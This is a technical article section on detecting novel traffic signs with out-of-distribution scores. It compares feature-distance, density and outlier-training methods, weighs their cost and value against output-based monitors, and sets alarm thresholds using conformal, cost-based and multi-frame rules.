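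To fix this, they divide every feature vector by its length before computing the means, the covariance and the distance. This lowered FPR95 on NINCO to 31.3%, and the detector passed all 17 synthetic tests. Averaged over 44 ImageNet models and five novel datasets, FPR95 was 52.7% for softmax confidence, 49.0% for the maximum logit, 42.5% for the plain Mahalanobis distance and 34.9% for the normalized one. The effect varied a lot between models. Normalization cut FPR95 from 95.5% to 44.5% on a ResNet-50 trained to group images of the same class, but raised it from 49.5% to 52.0% on another ResNet-50.

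The normalized distance is therefore a better first choice than any output score in this comparison. There is less reason to rely on it for traffic signs, because even feature-based scores missed most of the near-novel images that Rozumnyi and colleagues collected.

### Distance from individual training images

A class mean describes a class poorly if the class's images form several clusters, such as day and night photographs of the same sign. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) uses individual training images instead. The detector scales the new image's features to length 1 and uses the distance to the $k$-th closest training image as the novelty score. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) computes the same distance for every reference image and sets the threshold so that only a chosen share of them exceed it.

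An earlier version of the idea, from Mandelbaum and Weinshall (2017) in *Distance-based Confidence Score for Neural Network Classifiers*, can miss novel inputs. It weights each neighbour by $e^{-d}$, where $d$ is its distance, and computes the predicted class's share of the total weight. If all the neighbours of a new sign are "limit 80" signs, this share is 1 however far away they are. As with softmax, dividing by the total removes the overall size, which might have revealed the novelty.

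In their test, the known data were photographs of ten kinds of object and the novel data were house numbers. With an ordinary network, the distance score had an AUROC of 0.798 and entropy had 0.810. The distance score beat entropy, 0.870 to 0.857, only after they retrained the network to place images of the same class close together and different classes apart (a form of metric learning). An engineer who cannot retrain the classifier could not get this improvement.

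### Density models and OpenMax

A density model estimates how common a set of features is among known images and gives rarer ones a higher novelty score. One common choice is a Gaussian mixture, which describes the known data as a sum of bell-shaped clouds. (Researchers have also tried density forests, built from decision trees, on satellite images.)

Li and colleagues found that a less accurate density model can be a better detector. They fitted a Gaussian mixture to the ImageNet features of a ResNet-50, then moved its covariance towards the identity matrix. The fit got steadily worse, but detection improved throughout.

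They explain this with a one-dimensional example. Known values cluster around 0 and novel ones around 2, with the same spread. A perfect model of the known values treats −2 and 2 as equally rare and so equally novel, although −2 is almost certainly known. A model wrongly centred far to the left ranks every value correctly, because its novelty score rises from left to right. Novelty depends on the ratio of an input's likelihood among novel data to its likelihood among known data, and a model of the known data supplies only the denominator. Larger models have the same problem. A Diffusion Transformer, a modern image generator, failed badly when they used its training loss as the score.

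OpenMax, from *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015), adds an "unknown" output to a trained classifier. According to the summary in *MetaMax* (2022), the engineer first averages the logits of each class's training images, then fits a Weibull distribution, a curve suited to extreme values, to the largest distances between that average and the class's correctly classified images. For a new image, OpenMax lowers the top few logits according to how extreme the image's distance is, creates a logit for "unknown", and applies softmax to all $K+1$ values.

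Suppose a new sign has logits (7, 12, 5), and the curve for the second class rates the sign's distance from that class's average as 90% extreme. If OpenMax revises only the top class, it moves 90% of the 12 to a new "unknown" output. The logits become (7, 1.2, 5) with 10.8 for "unknown", which gets a probability of about 97%. But if (7, 12, 5) is the average for real "limit 80" signs, the distance is 0 and OpenMax changes nothing. Because OpenMax works on the logits, it cannot detect a new 60 sign whose logits match those of a known 80.

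The number of extreme distances used for the fit also matters. In the original experiments, using more improved OpenMax's rejection of unknown images, but beyond 20 its overall performance on the validation set declined. OpenMax has not had an advantage in later comparisons. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, *Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection via Local Neuroplasticity* (2025) reports an average AUROC of 0.890 for OpenMax and 0.898 for plain softmax confidence. The Mahalanobis distance scored 0.879, and a "relative" variant, which subtracts the distance to the average of all classes combined, scored 0.914.

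### The cost on a vehicle computer

The table lists estimates of what each score adds for a classifier with three classes, 2,048 features and 50,000 training images. The estimates assume that each number takes four bytes and that as much as possible is computed in advance. The density model reduces the features to 128 dimensions, then uses 64 clouds.

| Score | What the car stores | Memory | Multiplications per image |
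|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMax | Average logits and Weibull curves | Under 1 kB | Under 100 |
| Gaussian mixture | Reduction matrix and clouds | 1.1 MB | 0.3 million |
| Mahalanobis | Class means and covariance | 17 MB | 4 million |
| Nearest neighbour | Features of every training image | 410 MB | 102 million |

A ResNet-50 already needs roughly 4 billion multiplications to process an image, so arithmetic is not the main obstacle for any of these methods, but memory can be. If the car scores 30 sign images a second one at a time, an exhaustive nearest-neighbour search reads about 12 GB of stored features every second, competing with everything else on the computer. *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* (2026) also warns that distance-based scores can add substantially to memory use and running time, and halves the memory needed by storing each number in two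 bytes.

Mandelbaum and Weinshall cut the stored set to 5% of its size without losing performance, and estimated that approximate search over a million images would take at most 5 million operations. But their score depends on the classes of the neighbours. A detector that uses the distance itself may suffer more from a smaller set, because known signs then have fewer close neighbours. Relying on any of these figures would require timing the detector on the actual vehicle computer, whose software must also give access to the features.

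### When the features miss the difference

Li and colleagues trained a small network on images of airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on images of dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and using Mahalanobis distance to detect the dogs as novel gave an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

A simple classifier was trained directly on the features of both known and novel ImageNet-style images, which no real detector could do, to find out how much any feature score could achieve. Even this classifier could not completely separate the harder datasets from the known images. Where the features did contain the difference, the Mahalanobis distance often obscured it by also counting irrelevant differences. Using the novel images to pick the most useful feature directions raised the distance's AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best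 directions for one novel dataset made detection worse on others, so an engineer can't select them in advance.

Li and colleagues combined features with output confidence by adding a normalized Mahalanobis score to softmax confidence. This improved results on textures for some models but gave no clear advantage on new kinds of object. Combining the two does not help when an input's features and logits are both indistinguishable from those of a known sign.

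### Teaching the network to be unsure

Outlier exposure changes the network itself. During training, the engineer mixes in auxiliary outliers, which are images that belong to none of the known classes, and penalizes the network for being confident about them. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, has two terms:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{known}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x')\Big]$$

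The first term is the ordinary training loss, which falls as the share for the correct class $y$ rises. The second is smallest when all $K$ classes have equal shares for the outlier $x'$, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. With three classes, an outlier with shares of 99.2%, 0.7% and 0.1% adds about 4.0 to the loss before weighting, while one with equal shares adds 1.1. The detector still uses softmax confidence once deployed, so it requires no extra computation in the car.

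The network learns to give low confidence to the outliers in its training data, but it may not do so for other kinds of outliers. *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2017) tested an equivalent loss on two datasets, using each in turn as the known data and the other as the training outliers. The table gives the outlier detection rate at the threshold that accepts 95% of known images.

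| Known data | Outliers in training | Novel data in the test | Ordinary training | With outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 47.4% | 99.9% |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 49.0% | 100.0% |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | LSUN (scenes) | 46.3% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | House numbers | 13.7% | 99.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | TinyImageNet | 13.6% | 9.9% |
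| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | LSUN (scenes) | 14.0% | 10.5% |

In the lower half, the network learned to detect house numbers almost perfectly but became slightly worse at detecting other outliers. Testing only on the kind of outlier used in training would have missed this decline. Results in the upper half were much better, probably because the varied photographs used as training outliers there covered more of the possible outliers than house numbers did in the lower half.

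Retraining a traffic-sign classifier with photographs of bedrooms or animals as outliers would teach it that these are not signs, but it could still mistake an unfamiliar 60 limit sign for an 80. Foreign signs or drawings of invented signs would be more relevant, but the network might learn to detect a foreign typeface or the look of a drawing instead of unfamiliar signs. Developers of driving systems have also created outliers for training by pasting objects from other photographs into road scenes. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (2025) names overfitting to those objects as the main risk and notes how little research there is on which outliers to choose.

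#### Synthetic outliers

If no suitable outliers exist, the engineer can generate them close to the known data. Lee and colleagues used two clusters of points in a plane to show why closeness helps. When they scattered 100 outliers over a large square, the classifier remained overconfident just outside the clusters. Scattering the same number over a smaller square around the clusters made it unsure everywhere outside them.

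For images, they trained a generator network together with the classifier. The generator's loss rewards images that resemble the known ones but on which the classifier has low confidence, so the generator tends to produce images at the edges of the known classes. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, the detection rate for LSUN scenes rose from 14.0% to 39.1%, which still left about three in five undetected. The loss used no real outliers, but they tuned the training settings on 1,000 images from each novel dataset, so the method relied on some advance knowledge of the novel data.

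Later methods skip the image generator. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes one of them, VOS, which estimates the distribution of each class's features and draws artificial outliers from its sparse edges. Because these outliers are lists of features rather than images, they cannot introduce a distinction that the features lack. Another approach blends a known image with an outlier, pixel by pixel, and trains the network to be less confident about the blend. *Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) builds on this approach for classes that closely resemble one another, so it could plausibly work for signs.

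Training with outliers to lower a classifier's confidence can also reduce its accuracy. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without outliers. Adding outliers improved detection on most of the novel datasets, but it reduced accuracy on the ordinary test images, and by more than 10% on known classes under changed conditions. A traffic sign classifier trained this way might detect more new signs but misread more known ones in fog.

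#### An explicit "unknown" class

An engineer can also give outliers their own class, rather than training the classifier to assign them equal probability across the known classes. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026) did this for plant diseases by adding a sixth output to a five-class classifier and using its probability as the novelty score. Adding the output to an already tuned network disturbed the features it had learned, so training was restarted from a network pre-trained on ImageNet. The paper treats the result as roughly an upper bound on what is possible when developers already know and have labelled the novelties, and calls that a demanding assumption in practice. The same condition limited Li and colleagues' "other" class of cups and skyscrapers.

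### An early test on road users

Nitsch, Itkina and colleagues, from ETH Zurich, Stanford and the lidar company Ibeo, wanted a method that needed no collection of real outliers and only one pass through the network. Their 2020 paper, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Automotive Perception*, combined generated outliers with distances from class averages.

They trained a classifier jointly with a generator, much as Lee and colleagues had done, and then computed the average logits of each class. For each new image, the detector takes the class with the largest softmax share and computes the cosine similarity between the image's logits and that class's average. Cosine similarity depends on the angle between the two vectors but not on their lengths, so it can separate signs that have identical softmax shares. For the earlier pair of signs, with logits (12, 7, 5) and (6, 1, −1), the similarity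 to an average of (12, 7, 5) is 1 for the first and 0.81 for the second.

The known images were cut-outs from two driving datasets, KITTI with four classes (car, truck, cyclist and pedestrian) and nuScenes with ten. The novel images were the ImageNet test set. The table gives the areas under two precision-recall curves. The "in" figure falls when novel images are accepted as known, and the "out" figure falls when known images are flagged as novel.

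| Training and score | KITTI, in / out | nuScenes, in / out |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, softmax confidence | 62% / 86% | 65% / 82% |
| Ordinary, cosine similarity | 81% / 80% | 89% / 83% |
| Generated outliers, softmax confidence | 79% / 95% | 75% / 91% |
| Generated outliers, cosine similarity | 90% / 90% | 92% / 88% |

The distance helped even without retraining, and combining the two changes gave the best "in" figures. Test-time dropout with 100 passes per image reached only 55% on either dataset. Accuracy on known road users hardly changed, going from 94.1% to 93.3% on KITTI and from 88.6% to 88.9% on nuScenes. With generated outliers, however, softmax confidence still gave better "out" figures.

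Nitsch and colleagues also report detection accuracy, the share of correct decisions at the best possible threshold. With generated outliers, cosine similarity raised accuracy from 84.6% to 89.6% on KITTI but was slightly less accurate than softmax confidence on nuScenes (87.1% against 87.4%). These figures are optimistic because finding the best threshold requires the scores of the novel test images. Three scores also have the same accuracy on KITTI (84.61%), so the measure may depend heavily on the mix of known and novel images.

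The larger weakness is the novel data. ImageNet photographs differ from cut-outs of road scenes in camera, framing and background, and some of them show cars. The closest to a realistic test was a photograph of a Fiaker, a horse-drawn carriage found in Vienna. Softmax confidence accepted it as a car even after training with generated outliers, but cosine similarity flagged it as novel. This result is encouraging, but one photograph is too little to estimate detection rates on the road.

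Cosine similarity also beat the Mahalanobis distance in this study, possibly because it ignores the length of the feature vector. Müller and Hein found that this length distorted the Mahalanobis distance in their networks. Once they normalized the features, the Mahalanobis distance outperformed cosine-based scores in their comparisons.

### Is access to the inside worth having?

A feature score that works may be no better than a good monitor built from the output alone. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (September 2026) tested this on two driving networks in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*. For each network, they trained one monitor on internal ("latent") features, one on the output and other readily available information, and usually a third on both.

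The first network, LaneSegNet, draws a map of nearby lanes from seven cameras. A frame counted as a failure if the predicted lanes were on average more than 0.5 m from the true ones. The internal monitor reached an AUROC of 0.780, while the output monitor reached 0.825 using 167 numbers computed from the predicted lanes, such as their confidence, length, curvature and overlap.

The second network, VAD, plans the car's path for the next three seconds. Its output monitor received 24 numbers describing the car's current motion, the driving command (such as "turn left") and the planned path. The internal monitor received 512 features from the planner. The table gives the AUROC for each kind of failure.

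| Failure to predict | Internal features | Output and state | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane map off by more than 0.5 m | 0.780 | 0.825 | 0.811 |
| Planned path more than 2 m from the human driver's, on average | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| More than 1 m to one side after three seconds | 0.875 | 0.909 | 0.903 |
| Final heading off by more than 10° | 0.910 | 0.922 | 0.925 |
| Less than 1 m from another road user | 0.705 | 0.703 | not reported |
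| Contact with the road boundary | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |

Adding internal features to the output monitor gave no statistically significant improvement. For the lane maps, AUROC changed by −0.0135 (95% confidence interval −0.035 to 0.008). Advani and colleagues also tried combining the finished scores instead of the features, which raised AUROC by 0.007, but the interval still included zero. When this combined monitor rejected the riskiest 20% of frames, the failure rate among the rest was 32.78% instead of 32.86%, a negligible difference.

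A monitor that receives the planned path may have an unfair advantage, because the path is part of the definition of its own error. The last two rows of the table partly address this concern, because the monitor receives no information about other road users or the road boundary. The advantage disappears for clearance but persists for boundary contact. The heading result is more doubtful. The driving command alone reached 0.795, because heading errors are common in turns and rare on straight roads, and all the monitors were close to guessing on strongly curved paths.

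The choice of comparison could easily have reversed the conclusion. For a combined failure measure (a path error above 2 m or a new collision), the internal monitor scored 0.844, compared with 0.815 for the planned path and command, 0.753 for the car's motion and command, and 0.900 for all of these signals together. Comparing the monitor with either of the first two alone would have made internal access look valuable.

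Scores that measured only how unusual the internal features were, without training on failures, did worse. On the lane maps, a Gaussian mixture reached at most 0.729. On the planner, mixtures fitted to image and bird's-eye-view features reached 0.500 and 0.526 for the combined failure measure, at or near chance.

The audit covers two networks and fairly simple monitors, which predict errors in maps and planned paths, not novel classes. It also excludes frames in which no predicted lane matched a real one. The result may not hold for signs. A lane map has enough detail that jagged or overlapping lines can reveal a mistake, whereas a three-class sign classifier outputs only three numbers, and a new sign can produce the same three as a known one. The monitors also learned from thousands of labelled failures, which nobody has for signs that have not been introduced yet. The same test can still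 be used for signs, by building the strongest possible alarm from the output, adding the internal features, and checking whether detection improves on the same held-out signs.

### What the builder is free to change

With a frozen classifier, the normalized Mahalanobis distance is the feature score to try first, alongside the maximum logit. Setting it up takes one run through the training images, and using it adds little computation. If the supplier exposes only the logits, the builder can use only the output scores, OpenMax and cosine similarity, none of which can separate two signs with identical logits. Asking the supplier for the features would be worthwhile before putting much effort into refining these scores.

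If retraining is possible, the builder should find outliers that resemble signs and keep at least one family of them, such as all signs with an invented pictogram, out of training. Testing on that family gives a better indication of how well the classifier will detect new signs than testing on more outliers of the kinds used in training. Because retraining changes the features, the builder also has to recompute any class means and recheck accuracy on known signs in fog and at night.

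A builder with room for a second model can use information that the classifier never learned. One option is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and tries to reconstruct it, on the assumption that it will reconstruct unfamiliar images badly. Rausch, Motamedi Sedeh and Zhang (2021), in *Autoencoder-based Semantic Novelty Detection*, trained one on seven of the ten handwritten digits. It flagged letters reliably but missed 83% of images of the three omitted digits, which shared too many strokes with the known ones. A simple classifier with a confidence threshold missed only 14 of 100 new digits but 69 of 100 letters.

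Rausch and colleagues then narrowed the autoencoder's middle layer to seven units, one for each known class, and ran the classifier on both the original image and the reconstruction. If the two labels differed, the system raised an alarm. It flagged all 100 new digits and all 100 letters, but also 20 of 100 known digits. At that rate, a car passing 200 familiar signs in an hour would raise 40 false alarms. It would also have to run the autoencoder and a second classification for every sign.

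The second model could also be a large network pre-trained on a much wider range of images, which is more likely to have learned the features that set a new sign apart. Li and colleagues found that broader pre-training generally improved detection. But even with the largest network they tested, which was trained on images from across the internet, any score computed from its features would still have had an error of more than 5% on new ImageNet-like classes.

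## Setting the alarm threshold

After choosing a score, the engineer has to set its threshold. Ideally, the threshold would balance missed novel signs against false alarms. As *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) notes, that takes examples of both known and novel signs, and nobody can photograph a sign that doesn't exist yet. But pictures of known signs are enough to set the false-alarm rate, so most procedures begin with them.

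### A quantile of held-out scores

The engineer sets aside images of known signs that were not used in training, preferably taken with the car's camera on the kinds of roads and in the weather where it will drive. The engineer then runs the trained classifier on these images, sorts the resulting scores, and sets the threshold so that the tolerated share of scores lies above it. With 999 held-out images and a tolerated false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is the 50th highest score, and any image that scores higher raises an alarm.

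Setting the alarm threshold on the training images tends to produce more false alarms than intended. Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, set thresholds on training data for a 10% false-alarm rate and got 19.4% on test data, averaged over 96 combinations of networks and datasets. Thresholds set on held-out test data gave 10.0%.

Copying a threshold from another network is unsafe because the same threshold can produce different miss rates. Sandireddy (2026), in *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, ran two detectors on the same photographs with a confidence threshold of 0.5. One missed 17.3% of the images that showed fire or smoke, and the other missed 8.4%. To miss only 5%, the first needed a threshold of about 0.28 and the second 0.42. A sign classifier therefore needs a new threshold after every retraining, even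 if its accuracy hasn't changed.

A correct overall rate can hide a bad one for a single class. Suppose 900 of 1,000 held-out images show speed limits and 100 show stop signs. If 2% of the speed limits and 32% of the stop signs raise an alarm, the overall rate is exactly 5%, yet the car discards almost a third of its stop signs. *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) describes this problem in tissue images, where a threshold that accepted 99% of all scores suited healthy tissue but rejected a significant share of the known abnormalities. The remedy there was a separate threshold for each predicted class $k$:

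$$\tau_k = Q_{1-\alpha}\big(\{s_i : \hat{y}_i = k\}\big)$$

Here $Q_{1-\alpha}$ is the value that a share $\alpha$ of the scores exceed. The formula uses the predicted class $\hat{y}_i$ because the true one is unknown on the road. A novel sign's score is then compared with the threshold for whichever class the classifier mistakes it for, so the engineer can choose a stricter threshold for labels that are dangerous to get wrong, such as "limit 80" or a priority sign. But each threshold is estimated from fewer images. With 100 stop signs, the threshold for a 5% rate depends on the five highest scores.

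For the same reason, the engineer should compute the false-alarm rate separately for night, rain, fog and low sun.

### What a conformal threshold guarantees

Statisticians have a version of this procedure that comes with a proof. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, compare a new input $x$ with $n$ held-out inputs. With scores that rise with novelty, its conformal p-value is

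$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s(x)\}}{n+1}$$

and the system raises an alarm if $p(x) \le \alpha$. With 999 images and $\alpha$ = 5%, this happens when at most 49 of them score as high as the new one, which is the same rule as before.

The proof assumes that a new sign of a known type is exchangeable with the held-out ones, meaning that every ordering of the 1,000 images is equally probable. The new sign is then equally likely to take any rank, so it has a 5% chance of landing in the top 50. This holds regardless of how good the score is or how its values are distributed. *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020) applied this method to simulated self-driving, and *CODiT* (2022) extended it to sequences of driving images.

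The 5% is an average over all the held-out sets an engineer might have collected. Bates and colleagues warn that an "unlucky" set can give systematically too many false alarms. With 999 images, about one set in twenty gives an actual false-alarm rate above 6.2%, which most engineers could accept. The relative error is larger for strict targets. For a 0.1% target, the threshold is the highest of the 999 scores, and about one set in twenty gives an actual rate above 0.3%. With fewer than 999 images, the alarm could never fire at that target, because the smallest possible p-value with $n$ images is $1/(n+1)$. Bates and colleagues also construct adjusted p-values that hold for all but a small, chosen share of held-out sets, though these sometimes detect less.

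The false-alarm guarantee does not bound the share of novel signs that the alarm catches. A detector that ignored the image and drew a random number would satisfy the guarantee while flagging 5% of familiar signs and only 5% of novel ones. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) proves a similar bound for quantile thresholds and states that controlling false positives does not limit misses.

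A guarantee on misses requires labelled examples of whatever the alarm should catch. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) calibrates its monitor on such data to bound the chance of missing a perception fault. Sandireddy set the threshold on pictures of fires and met a 5% miss target on average for both detectors. But the detectors missed 8.2% and 8.6% of the images that showed only smoke, and met the target only because they missed fewer of the easier images. Some fires had a score of zero, so no usable threshold could have caught them. Likewise, a guarantee calibrated on invented signs would cover new signs that resemble them, on average, but could fail for those that differ from a known sign by one digit.

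### Calibrated confidence and Chow's rule

Setting the threshold at a quantile controls how often known signs raise an alarm, but doesn't account for the consequences of alarms and errors. To weigh those consequences, the engineer needs the probability that a label is correct. Softmax confidence can serve as that probability for known classes if it is calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 80% of labels given with 80% confidence are correct.

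The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. The tester sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin $b$ by its number of images $n_b$:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}(b) - \text{confidence}(b)\big|$$

Temperature scaling, the most common correction, divides all logits by a temperature $T$ before softmax, as ODIN does, but its aim is to make confidence match accuracy. The engineer fits $T$ on labelled held-out data by minimizing the ordinary training loss, $-\log p_y$ (*When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?*, 2026). A $T$ above 1 flattens the probabilities and a $T$ below 1 sharpens them. Accuracy cannot change because the top class stays the same (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, 2026). With $T = 2$, confidence for the "limit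 50" sign with logits (6, 3, 1, 0) drops from 94.4% to 73.8%.

Older networks tend to be overconfident, but Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found in *Beyond Overconfidence* that several newer ones are underconfident on familiar data. Temperature scaling reduced the calibration error of ConvNeXt, which has 86.2% accuracy on ImageNet, from 0.094 to 0.016. An engineer who assumed ConvNeXt was overconfident and flattened its predicted probabilities would have increased the error.

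With calibrated confidence, the best threshold follows from the costs. Let $p$ be the probability that the label is correct. Acting on a wrong label costs $c_E$, an alarm costs $c_A$ whether or not the label was right, and acting on a correct label costs nothing. Using the label then costs $(1-p)\,c_E$ on average, so an alarm is cheaper when $(1-p)\,c_E > c_A$, or

$$p < 1 - \frac{c_A}{c_E}$$

Chow's rule, from 1970, sets the alarm threshold according to how bad an error is relative to an alarm. If an error is 20 times as bad, the car should raise an alarm whenever confidence is below 0.95.

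The same reasoning can account for some sign errors being more serious than others. Suppose that reading a 50 limit as 80 has a loss of 20, and reading an 80 limit as 50 has a loss of 5. If a sign has shares of 93% for "limit 80" and 7% for "limit 50", using the label "limit 80" has an expected loss of 0.07 × 20 = 1.4, so an alarm has the lower loss. If the shares are swapped, using the label "limit 50" has an expected loss of 0.07 × 5 = 0.35, and the car should use the label. The simple rule would raise an alarm in both cases.

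Chow's rule depends on accurate probabilities. If a network assigns 97% confidence to labels that are right 92% of the time, using each label has an expected cost of 0.08 × 20 = 1.6, but the rule raises no alarm. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) states that the exact probabilities the rule requires are impossible to know in practice. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites earlier work that found the rule performed poorly when the estimates were well off and proposed separate thresholds for different classes instead.

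An engineer who doubts the probabilities can try every threshold on labelled held-out images and keep the one with the lowest total loss. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) offers this as one option for an object detector. The other is Chow's rule with the penalties reversed, so that discarding a real object is worse than keeping a false one. The detector keeps a candidate object if its estimated probability of being real is at least $1/(1+\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the number of false alarms worth accepting to avoid one miss. At $\lambda = 20$, it keeps any candidate with a probability above 4.8%.

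Like softmax, the rule also assumes that every sign belongs to a known class. If the sign is novel with probability $q$, the label is correct with probability $(1-q)\,p$. With $p = 0.99$ and $q = 0.1$ this is 0.89, so the car should raise an alarm even though the confidence $p$ is above 0.95.

*Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) derives the best possible rule for this situation. The rule adds a term to Chow's rule for how typical the image is of novel inputs relative to known ones. The paper also proves that a threshold on confidence alone can be arbitrarily bad. For example, if three known classes fit an image equally well, confidence is 33% whether the chance of a novel sign is 1% or 99%, so any fixed threshold treats the two cases the same.

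Estimating $q$ also requires a guess at how common novel signs are. If one sign in 10,000 is novel, an image must be over 500 times as likely among novel signs as among known ones for $q$ to reach 5%.

### When novel signs are rare

The rarity of novel inputs also determines what share of alarms is genuine. Suppose a car passes 200 signs an hour and one in 10,000 is novel. It would then meet a novel sign about once every 50 hours. The table compares two invented thresholds.

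| | Sensitive threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 0.1% |
| Detection rate | 95% | 60% |
| False alarms | 10 an hour | One every 5 hours |
| Genuine alarms | One every 53 hours | One every 83 hours |
| Missed novel signs | One every 1,000 hours | One every 125 hours |
| Share of alarms that are genuine | 0.2% | 5.7% |

The last row follows from a formula that *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives for rare events in general. With prevalence $\pi$, detection rate $D$ and false-alarm rate $F$,

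$$\text{share genuine} = \frac{\pi D}{\pi D + (1-\pi)F}$$

People often neglect $\pi$ and expect nearly every alarm from an accurate detector to be real. *Addressing the Pitfalls of Image-Based Structural Health Monitoring* (2024) discusses this error as the base-rate fallacy. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) measured the share of alarms that were real for one detector on three datasets. The share was 100% and 91% on two datasets made up mostly of real events. On the third, where only 10.5% of items were real events, it was 18.3%, close to the 17.7% that the formula predicted.

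The sensitive threshold detects far more novel signs, but it makes sense only if missing one is extremely harmful. Each hour, it adds about 9.8 false alarms and avoids 0.007 misses, or roughly 1,400 extra false alarms for each additional novel sign caught. People also learn to ignore frequent false alarms, which *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) calls alert fatigue, and some drivers will switch the system off.

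Even the strict threshold gives about 17 false alarms for each genuine one. At the same detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.006% for half of the alarms to be genuine. A conformal threshold at that level needs more than 16,000 held-out images to raise any alarms.

The calculation overstates the problem, because some alarms on known signs are useful. *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues, 2021) scores each alarm both as a detection of novelty and by its effect on the system. An alarm on a known input is always false by the first measure, but it is correct by the second if it cancels a wrong label. If the classifier misreads 2% of known signs and half of those raise an alarm, then two of the ten hourly false alarms prevent an error.

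### Combining frames

A car sees each sign in several video frames as it approaches, so the system can wait for repeated alarms before it reacts. Suppose it requires an alarm in at least four of five frames. If each frame has a 5% false-alarm rate and the frames are independent, the rate for the whole sign is

$$5 \times 0.05^4 \times 0.95 + 0.05^5 \approx 0.00003$$

or 0.003%. If the frames are fully correlated, all five raise an alarm or none does, and the rate stays at 5%.

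Real signs fall between these cases. If 1% of known signs are so faded that they trigger an alarm in every frame, and the remaining alarms are random, the rule removes nearly all the random ones and leaves a false alarm rate of about 1%. If frames are independent, the rule also raises a 95% detection rate per frame to 98% per sign, but lowers a 60% rate to 34%. It can't detect a new sign that looks familiar in every frame, and neither can any other way of counting frames.

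Waiting for several frames works well against errors that come and go. The speed-limit reader in *Modular Traffic Sign Recognition applied to on-vehicle real-time visual detection* (2009) produced no false sign that survived its tracking stage in 150 minutes of daytime video. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) reports that requiring events to persist sharply reduced false alarms. Many of the errors in both systems were presumably passing clutter. Waiting would probably help less with a faded sign, which stays faded until the car has passed it.

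Using several frames helped only slightly in a driving monitor with more persistent errors. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) used a lidar detector's internal features to predict whether the detector had missed an object. Using four frames instead of one raised AUROC from 0.686 to 0.704. At the threshold that caught 95% of the failures, the false-alarm rate fell from 81.8% to 75.9%, which is still far too high to use. Averaging the detector's confidence over four frames instead of using a single frame lowered AUROC from 0.436 to 0.423. Both values are worse than guessing, possibly because scenes with missed objects contain more objects, which raises the highest confidence in the scene.

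The engineer can calibrate on whole signs, which requires the signs to be exchangeable but assumes nothing about the correlation between frames within a sign. An alarm in four of five frames means that the fourth-highest score exceeds the threshold, so the engineer can use that score as the sign's score and take the quantile over held-out signs. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) similarly uses complete successful robot runs to bound the chance of a false alarm anywhere in a run. The held-out videos must go through the same software as in the car, because some sign readers, such as Edge-TSR in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), lock a label and carry it over to later frames.

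### Cumulative-sum tests

Counting alarms throws away how far each score was from the threshold. A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, keeps a running total instead:

$$W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + s_t - \zeta)$$

The offset $\zeta$ lies between the average score for known inputs and the average for novel ones, and the alarm fires when $W_t$ exceeds a limit $b$. Suppose known signs average 0.1 and novel signs 0.5, with $\zeta$ = 0.3 and $b$ = 0.7. Each ordinary frame subtracts 0.2 from $W_t$, which cannot go below zero. A single odd frame with a score of 0.9 raises $W_t$ from zero to 0.6, and three ordinary frames bring it back to zero. A novel sign adds 0.2 per frame and triggers the alarm on the fourth frame, even if none of its scores is unusually high.

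Weak evidence takes a long time to accumulate. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) estimates the delay of a related sequential test by dividing $\log(1/\alpha)$ by the average evidence per observation. For a 1% false-alarm target ($\alpha = 0.01$) and evidence of 0.05 per observation, the delay is $\log(100)/0.05$, or about 92 observations. At 200 signs an hour, that takes nearly half an hour. A sum over successive signs can therefore detect a lasting change, such as a dirty lens or a region with different signs, but it would miss a single new sign every 50 hours. To detect that sign, the sum has to run over the frames captured as the vehicle approaches it.

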